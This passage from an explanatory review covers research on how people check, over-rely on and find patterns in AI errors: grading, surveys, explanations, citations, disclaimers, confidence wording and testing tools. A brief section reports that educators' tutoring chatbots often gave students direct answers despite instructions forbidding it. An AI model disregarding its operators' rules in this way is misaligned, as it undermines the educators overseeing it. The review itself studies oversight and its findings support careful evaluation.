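Participants saw almost no good advice, so the study also can't measure how well people tell good advice from bad, and its accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often people go wrong with an ordinary chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. They also didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so it is unclear how some of them managed to override the advice.

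Related work suggests that the effect on confidence isn't limited to film trivia. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI was accurate. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, a pattern Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Neither payment nor time pressure removed this pattern.

### An error in plain view

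People sometimes leave an error in place even when finding it takes almost no effort. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw one, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. A randomly assigned label attributed the grade to a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave the grade they thought was right.

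The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points in either case.

| | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Grade too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

For harsh grades, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points after adjustment for differences between the teachers, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. The unadjusted gap in the table is about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

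The label accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade were still 1.38 points off on average. They had the list of correct answers in front of them, so the effort of checking can't explain much of this. One possible reason is that a bad grade harms the student, not the teacher who leaves it unchanged, although no student was harmed here because the exercise was part of a survey. Another possible reason is that people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, whoever it came from.

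Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers to rate the grader. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh grades. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people see strictness in an AI as competence. This may be right, but the evidence is weak because teachers gave these ratings after they had chosen a grade, and on average they rated the colleague as more able than the AI even when the grade was harsh.

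The effect on harsh grades appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or rated their technical skills highly. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning", since one might expect these teachers to use AI most critically. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, because some of these comparisons are too uncertain to establish that the groups differ.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes grading hard, including ambiguous answers, fatigue and time pressure. Goulas and colleagues think these could make teachers defer to an AI more, or rely more on their own judgement. The experiment still shows that putting the evidence next to the output doesn't guarantee that a professional will act on it.

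### What people say about checking

Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

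A later survey found even fewer people who never check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American AI users how often they verify a chatbot's answers. Of these, 39 said never, 14 said always, and the rest were somewhere in between. About 39% said high stakes prompt them to check.

The reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues for not checking correspond quite closely to the terms of the inequality. Some trusted the AI, which amounts to thinking an error is unlikely. Several had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. Others used AI only for unimportant things, so they had little to lose. Some objected to the effort of checking, and one wrote that it "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

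Logs of actual browsing show much less checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Searches that produce summaries are more often full questions, which may partly explain the difference between 8% and 15%.

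Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* that even people asked to judge accuracy made little use of sources. They asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots and recorded how the students used the references. Students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to give precise rates, but the pattern is similar to Pew's.

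The surveys can show more checking than the logs even if everyone answers truthfully, because the surveys count people and the logs count searches or references. A person who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say that she checks sometimes. If everyone did the same, 100% of people would report checking, while the logs would show it for 2% of answers. Some people probably also exaggerate, since checking sounds responsible.

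Surveys and click logs also measure checking differently. Some survey respondents read the answer through and look further only if something seems off. A click log would not record that reading, a question to a colleague or a new search. People may also open a source out of curiosity rather than to check the answer.

Logs do not always show less checking than surveys. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 41% of participants consulted a non-AI source on every question, about three times the share who told Kelley and colleagues that they always check. Yazan's participants had a search button on the page, faced hard factual questions, and knew that an extension was recording their visits. People evidently can check a lot when the setting encourages it, so neither figure is a good estimate of how much they check on an ordinary day at work.

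What prompts people to check an output may matter more than how often they check. In the Kelley survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves effort for the answers that seem most likely to be wrong, but it misses the many wrong answers that look fine. An answer can look complete, for example, and still be false. A participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) skipped checking because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information".

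Kelley and colleagues warn that users who check only when a result looks suspicious will miss errors that are hard to spot. The office worker might well notice if the chatbot quoted a clause that wasn't in her contract, but she would have no reason to check if it cited a real court decision about a different kind of clause.

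## What helps a user judge a single output

An interface could give the office worker a reason to check, for example by marking the part of the answer most likely to be wrong. It could also make checking so quick that she does it even without a specific reason. Researchers have tested both kinds of aid. Many of them lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but people often accept fewer right answers too.

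### Explanations and sources

If someone asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it will usually answer yes or no and then give some population figures. An explanation like this should help the user judge the answer, since they can check the figures for mistakes but have little to check in a bare "yes".

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants accepted nine of those wrong answers. They then repeated the questions using suggested prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Participants' answers stayed the same in 44 of 47 repeats, but their confidence rose in 19 repeats and fell in eight.

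Checking sources seemed more useful. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking the sources.

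Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared using real chatbots. Theta was right half the time, which participants didn't know. Its answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows the share of Theta's answers that people accepted.

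| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted answers shown on their own more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one.

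An explanation alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (an odds ratio of about 1.8) and of wrong answers by 4.6 points, though the experiment did not clearly show that the two increases differed. People rated the justification about equally good for right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51). When Theta was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one. The explanations seem to have satisfied people without helping them judge the answer.

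Showing sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between the two effects was statistically clear. But people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and adding an explanation to the sources raised that share to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction.

Some explanations revealed the error. Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

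A consistent paragraph of plausible facts is much harder to check than the highlighted routes in the maze experiments. For example, a user who doesn't know the population of Brazil can check the paragraph's arithmetic but not the figures it uses.

### Whether people open the sources

Most participants in Kim's experiment (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. Overall, participants opened a source in about 26% of the cases where they could, compared with 64% in the think-aloud sessions, where a researcher was watching.

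When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so opening them may not explain all of the difference. Although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened at least one still got the wrong answer 63% of the time.

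This experiment used good sources, so it can't show what happens when a source fails to support the claim. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tests a closer case. The researchers added zero, one or five citations to a commercial chatbot's answers and made some of the citations random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, although suspicion may have led them to check.

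*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) gives little reason to think that people notice bad links. In this large experiment, participants who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more. The researchers expected this extra attention to help people spot invalid references. But invalid links in the first answer made no clear difference to how much people trusted that answer, or to their overall trust.

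These two studies measured trust, not reliance, but they suggest that the mere presence of links can reassure users. A user who sees three links may assume that somebody has already checked the output against them.

A dead link is easy to recognize once someone clicks on it. The problem with the office worker's court decision is harder to notice, because the link would work and she would have to read the decision carefully to see that the case didn't fit her clause. An interface can make this easier to check by showing the relevant passage beside the claim. The eight AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to plain links because excerpts took less effort to check. But an excerpt could also mislead, for example by quoting the court's conclusion and leaving out the sentence that describes the clause.

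### Arguments for both answers

A chatbot's explanation normally supports only one answer. If the office worker could read the best case for "enforceable" next to the best case for "not enforceable", they might recognize the wrong answer by its weak argument. This idea interests researchers working on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise models with more knowledge than they have.

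In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of it with 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few people can rely on their own knowledge of these subjects. Participants first gave an estimate, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then answered again. Half also read a model-written argument for each option before the discussion. The model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

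People who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so both groups would have scored slightly higher by copying its direct answers.

The arguments made people more cautious, in that they moved less toward the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they also did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested whether the arguments made people more selective, by comparing how far they moved toward right answers and toward wrong ones, but the result was inconclusive. People who read both arguments gave somewhat less accurate final probabilities. Seeing a decent case for each side may just make readers less sure of every answer.

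In 72 conversations, the person got the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the discussion and gave arguments for it, so the person didn't have to overrule it. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways. Questioning can therefore work, although on average people using the model did no better than the model alone.

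The main experiment, in the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also got a list of suggested research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

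The suggestions didn't help. People who had them scored 73%, against 74% for those without them, and GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Subject experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. On average, they thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. Their confidence in right answers rose more, so the research had some value. But many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One who endorsed a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The office worker could easily do the same. If she searches for an hour and finds nothing against the chatbot's answer, that may be because the answer is right or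 because she doesn't know what a lawyer would search for.

Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who discussed questions with a model did better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those conversations and suggest a mundane reason for part of the gain. On factual questions, people may have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't require skill at spotting the model's errors, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the user can.

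### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

A designer may prefer to leave the content of an answer alone and add a signal about how far to trust it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of changing a chatbot's advice in an experiment with 400 people:

- A disclaimer at the end of every answer began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
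- Uncertainty highlighting colored some words red or pink to show that the model was less certain of them.
- An implicit answer argued for a conclusion without stating it, so that people had to work it out.

All participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good about half the time, and answered again. A control group saw the advice unchanged.

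Like Schemmer and colleagues, Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They also counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. The results for the LSAT questions were as follows.

| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
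| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced overreliance, by between 12 and 19 points, but a user's overreliance can fall without her getting any better at telling good advice from bad. If she responded to a warning by ignoring a random fifth of the advice she would otherwise have followed, her overreliance would fall by 11 points. Starting from the figures for unchanged advice, she would now follow 53% of the good advice and 45% of the bad.

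With highlighting, people followed about as much good advice as this random skeptic and somewhat less bad advice. Bo and colleagues measured discrimination by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. The ratio was 1.17 for unchanged advice and 1.35 with highlighting, a difference that could well be due to chance. The implicit answer had a ratio of 1.54, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

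One likely problem with the highlights is that they measured how probable the model's wording was, rather than whether its claims were correct. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Bo and colleagues marked tokens in red when this probability fell below about 37%. But a low probability may mean only that the model could have phrased the sentence differently. For example, "binding", "valid" and "enforceable" could each get a low probability even if the model was consistent about the legal conclusion. A false date can also get a high probability, which would leave it unmarked. The researchers reminded participants that the colors meant uncertainty, but didn't tell them how it was calculated.

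Highlighting also lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was, and of how confident it made them. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

The plain disclaimer did best. It was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio, to 1.62, and it added little time. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under good and bad advice, so it gave no information about which was which. Perhaps it prompted people to read more closely. The result could also be due to chance, because the effect appeared on just two LSAT questions and not on the jars, and the researchers made many comparisons. In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students took diagnostic advice.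 Bo and colleagues themselves expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as users get used to seeing it.

### Confidence labels and hedged wording

A more direct approach is to say how confident the model is in the whole answer. Warren and colleagues tested this by showing each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's reply about gardening, physics or medicine. Some replies were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a confidence indicator, which was a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence in the reply. The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong replies.

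People rated the accuracy of replies marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Correct replies also received 3.77, and wrong replies 3.62. The confidence indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was true, and neither effect was large. People were rating a screenshot, so the ratings don't measure how many would have taken the pills.

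The interviews suggest that people disagree about what a confidence figure means. Some took "85%" to mean the chance that the reply was correct, and others the share of the reply that was accurate or came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A high-confidence label would give her a reason to check less than she would with no label.

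Ordinary words may be easier to understand than percentages, and they can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question, depending on the phrase that introduced it. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% after "I'm sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time after the neutral-sounding "I would answer it's".

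In another 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues added hedges to a medical search tool's answers, comparing first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." with impersonal wording. Warren and colleagues report that the hedges affected both reliance and trust, but that the effect depended heavily on the exact phrasing. A developer therefore can't assume that one expression of doubt will work as well as another.

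Because hedges affect users so strongly, it matters when the model uses them. If a chatbot begins every answer with "I'm not sure", users will presumably reject good and bad answers alike, or learn to skip the phrase. A hedge is more informative if the model uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and others in which explanations worded to match the model's internal confidence helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is probably the most promising use of uncertainty, but it doesn't help users catch errors to which the model assigns high confidence.

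### Making people think first

These signals help only if the user thinks about them. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept an output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might complete a checklist or have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought it to AI advice. They argued that people rarely evaluate each explanation on its merits, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. Their experiment had 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. The forcing designs were:

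- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone.

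The designs that reduced overreliance the most were also the least popular. This is a problem for commercial products, because users who dislike being slowed down can switch to a chatbot that doesn't do it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more on average than people who don't, even though the second group may have needed more help.

Later work with language models faces the same trade-off. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can add to mental load, worsen performance or reduce trust. The implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested are a form of cognitive forcing. In their jar task, the advice described how to estimate the number of beans but left out the final calculation. The share of people who moved toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share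 who moved toward good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Many people apparently decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort, much as the cost-benefit account would predict.

That experiment may also understate the effect of forcing. All participants, including the control group, had to answer before seeing any advice, which is one of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. The experiment therefore measured only what the other aids added to this step.

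*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from this literature that cognitive forcing and similar measures reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. That seems a fair summary of the average result. It makes sense because a delay gives people time to think but no new evidence.

### Showing the evidence first

Some newer designs also give users something to inspect during the pause. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. Its chatbot draws on a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases, which software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. Users can look through the retrieved relationships, trace them to sentences in the original papers, and see how the system interpreted the question. They can also correct the retrieved material and get a new answer.

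Lee and colleagues first watched five students use a plainer version, with a chat window beside two tables of evidence. The students tended to anchor on the chatbot's answer and to trust the tables too much because they looked orderly. Errors could also be hard to see. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the system failed to recognize spinach as a term and never looked it up. To catch this, the user had to notice that the table of recognized terms listed gout but not spinach.

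Six people with food-science experience then tried the full system. They inspected evidence before revealing the answer, and traced some discrepancies to how the system had matched terms in the question to the database. Some used their own knowledge to recognize that the database was incomplete. But if a fact was missing from both the retrieved evidence and the user's memory, nothing on the screen could reveal the gap. With six users and no comparison group, the study can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. It does show that experts can use a display like this to trace an error to its source, though people without their training would probably benefit less.

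*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested explanations shown alongside evidence to people judging whether claims were true. Some explanations gave reasons for the AI's verdict, and others described where its uncertainty came from. People rated both kinds about half a standard deviation more helpful than no explanation. Several compared the explanation with the evidence to look for mistakes, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. The helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that people judged the claims better, because Theta's justifications got equally good ratings whether its answers were right or wrong.

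### A test for any aid

An aid should lower people's acceptance of wrong outputs more than their acceptance of right ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a similar standard for a model's justifications, called error verifiability, which is how well they help people tell whether the answer is correct. Neither high ratings nor a fall in overreliance shows that a justification helps in this way.

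An aid that only makes people reject answers at random can pass the test. In Kim's experiment, people who saw bare answers accepted 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. If they had rejected a random fifth of the answers they accepted, acceptance would have fallen by 15.6 points for wrong answers and 13.4 points for right ones. The drop is larger for wrong answers only because people had accepted more of them to begin with. A safer test is whether an aid does better than rejecting the same number of answers at random. Sources did, since they lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones.

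An aid that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones may still not be worth having if the model is usually right. The highlights in the LSAT task, for example, lowered acceptance of bad advice by 18 points and of good advice by 14. Suppose this effect was real and would carry over to the office worker's chatbot. Suppose also that she checks every answer she doesn't accept, that each check takes three minutes and always shows whether the answer is right, and that each wrong answer she accepts leads to 20 minutes of rework.

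If the chatbot is wrong half the time, as in the experiment, then over 1,000 answers the highlights lead her to check 90 more wrong answers and 70 more right ones. These checks take 480 minutes and save 1,800 minutes of rework. If the chatbot is wrong only 10% of the time, she checks 18 more wrong answers and 126 more right ones, which takes 432 minutes and saves 360. The highlights then waste her time unless a missed mistake would take more than 24 minutes to fix, as it often would in a contract.

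## Finding patterns of failure across many outputs

A user who checks one answer may learn that it is wrong, but not whether the model usually gets that kind of question wrong. The ecologist might notice that her model missed a fox in a photograph taken at night and fix the label. To find out whether it regularly misses foxes at night, she has to look at many outputs together.

### How people test the models they build

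*Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) described how people without formal training in machine learning built models for their own purposes. The study drew on interviews with 14 such people and 10 consultants whom some of them had hired, and on 98 survey responses. These builders were more technical than the ecologist, since only one survey respondent couldn't program at all.

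Almost all of the 14 treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and some put a model into use once the figure "looked good". None of them doubted that their models were valid. The consultants were more cautious and watched a new model for weeks to see whether it worked. Checking less was sometimes enough. One man built a sensor that recognized household sounds, such as the ding of his microwave. It worked well only in his own home, which was the only place he needed it.

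Yang and colleagues proposed a design called test-driven machine teaching. Before training a model, the user picks test cases and gives the right answer for each. The tool warns her if the selection is lopsided, for example if every photograph contains a fox. After training, it shows the model's prediction on every test case, so she sees particular successes and failures as well as a percentage. The design was only a concept, and they did not evaluate it.

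Later work suggests that people need help choosing test cases. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 people each trained a model on their phone to tell apart three similar objects, such as three spice jars. The instructions said that the model should work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". Each person used 90 photographs for training and 15 new ones for testing. Thirty didn't vary their test photographs at all. When asked what they would do differently next time, 22 said they would change nothing. Those 22 people's models had scored an average of 0.981 out of 1 on their own tests, which may mean only that the tests were easy. Participants were doing a paid online task, so some may just have wanted to finish.

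People can now build a chatbot by writing instructions in plain language, then share it with a link. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 214 chatbots built by 87 educators on a course that included training in evaluating AI outputs. The educators tested most of their chatbots, but for 61% of those they did all the testing in a single day. Only 14% of the chatbots showed signs of repeated testing and revision.

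Xiao and colleagues compared what the builders had tried with what end users later did on the 36 chatbots that reached them. The builders had already tried 91% of the routine kinds of request. End users misused 14 of the chatbots, for example by trying to get answers to exercises or have their essays written for them. The builders had tested six of the 23 cases of misuse, counting each kind of misuse on each chatbot as one case.

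The gap mattered most for tutoring. Giving the answer outright accounted for 38% of failures with end users, but only 4% of failures in the builders' own tests. In 92% of these failures with end users, the chatbot's instructions already included a rule against giving direct answers. The builders had foreseen the problem but mostly hadn't checked whether the rule worked.

Chatbots that were tested more didn't fail less often. The study included only 36 chatbots, too few to rule out a benefit, but it makes sense that repeating the same friendly questions would reveal little.

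Even professionals don't always test systematically. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of people who build products on language models, found that some participants judged outputs by feel and that none ran comprehensive standard benchmarks to evaluate their products.

### Errors concentrated in a slice

A slice is a group of cases that share a property, and someone can measure a model's error rate on each slice separately. Suppose the ecologist's model has sorted 1,000 photographs, 900 taken by day and 100 at night.

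| | Photographs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Night | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 58 | 94.2% |

The model's overall accuracy is 94.2%, but 40 of its 58 errors are on a tenth of the photographs. If her foxes mostly come out at night, she most needs the model to get these photographs right.

She could easily miss this if she checked outputs one at a time. If she looks at 20 photographs chosen at random, she has only about a 19% chance of seeing two or more of the night errors, and a single one would look like a fluke.

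To find the slice, she needs a fair number of outputs, the right answer for each, and the idea of separating night photographs from day ones. If she labels 200 random photographs, about 20 will have been taken at night and 180 during the day. The model will be wrong on about eight of the night photographs and about four of the day ones.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide whether a slice is worth telling users about:

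- Coverage is the number of errors in the slice, divided by all the model's errors. For the night photographs it is 40/58, or 69%.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the slice, divided by the number of right ones. At night it is 40/60, or 0.67, compared with 18/882, or 0.02, by day.

A useful slice scores fairly high on both. The slice "all photographs" has 100% coverage, but a warning about it wouldn't help anyone decide which photographs to check.

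Very small slices can be misleading. Suppose the ecologist has five photographs taken in fog and the model gets two of them wrong. If its overall error rate is 5.8%, it would get at least two out of five wrong by chance about 3% of the time. If she looks at 50 groups of five, she should expect one or two to look this bad even if the model has no particular weakness.

Language models also fail more often on some slices of their inputs than on others. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, then looked for skills where the model got at least a third of the problems wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A GPT-4o user would have only one weak skill to remember, but knowing it would not help her anticipate most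 of the model's errors.

### Sorting outputs by confidence

A tool can help people find slices by sorting outputs so that likely errors come first. If the user has the right answers, it is good to start with the errors on which the model was most confident, because the user could not have spotted them from its confidence. Without the right answers, the tool can only sort outputs from least to most confident, which puts borderline cases first and confident errors last.

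Comparing two models can reveal some of those confident errors. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, added two charts to Sprite, a system for building image models from video. In their example, one model classified frames of construction site footage by how large a worker appeared, or as having no worker, and a second drew boxes around workers.

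The first chart was a timeline of the models' confidence, on which sudden dips stood out. The second was a scatterplot of one model's scores against the other's. If one model detected no worker in a frame and the other detected one with high confidence, one of them had to be wrong. The user could click on that frame's point to see the image and decide which model had made the error.

Twenty employees of a technology company, most of whom had never used machine learning on images, spent 20 minutes per model looking for errors. All could search the frames using database queries, with a researcher's help, and half also had the charts. The researchers sorted the errors people found into 11 kinds, such as errors involving motion blur. Across the 11 kinds, the chart group's totals were 223 images for the first model and 357 for the second, compared with 70 and 159 for the group without charts.

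These totals probably exaggerate the benefit, because neighboring video frames look much the same and a timeline makes it easy to collect a whole run of them. A better measure is how many people found each kind of error. On the first model, this averaged 5.6 of the ten people with charts and 3.6 of the ten without. Song and colleagues give no significance tests for these differences. They also didn't retrain the models, so it's unknown whether training on the collected images would have improved them.

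### Describing what the errors have in common

The ecologist can guess that night photographs might be a problem, but a chatbot user may not know how to divide her questions into groups. Some tools have a language model do the grouping. The user supplies the questions, the right answers and the chatbot's replies, and the tool describes what the failures have in common, such as "linear equations in one variable".

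Many of these tools are for developers. *CLEAR* (2025) presents one that groups a language model's errors into recurring issues and shows them to people who build models or applications. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically searches for new failures before grouping them.

The descriptions aren't always good. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on known slices and had another model rate how well each description matched the slice. Showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5 out of 5, depending on whose errors they were and which questions were used. A method from Mozannar and colleagues, which first clusters similar questions, never scored above 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important.

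Even a good description helps only if users can apply it. Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but this didn't make them more accurate when they answered exam questions with the model's help, possibly because knowing that the model is bad at a question doesn't tell people the right answer.

Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same descriptions but a different measure, asking 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the model would fail. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. They saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and no comparison group went without it, so practice may explain some of the gain.

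The lesson also made people worse at anticipating failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have matched some questions to descriptions that didn't apply. This could be dangerous, since someone who wrongly thinks her question falls in an area where the model is strong has a new reason not to check the answer.

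### Having a model propose the tests

Testers can also write new test cases instead of sorting old ones. An early tool, CheckList, let them write sentences with blanks and fill the blanks in many ways to produce many tests. In the user study in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a leading model. Those who used CheckList found significant bugs and created many more tests than those who worked without it, but they still had to think of what to test.

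AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced, shares that job with a language model. Suppose someone is testing a program that classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral:

1. The user starts with a few tests on a topic, each with an expected result. For example, the program should not classify "I am a racial minority" as negative.
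2. A language model writes dozens of similar tests.
3. AdaTest runs them through the program and puts the most likely failures at the top.
4. The user reads the top few, keeps those whose expected results make sense, and sorts them into topics.
5. The language model uses the tests she kept as examples for the next round.

This can lead users to failures they wouldn't have thought of. One person began with "This is not good", which the program gave no chance of being positive. A few suggestions later, the program was 94% confident that "I didn't think the eggs were very good" was positive.

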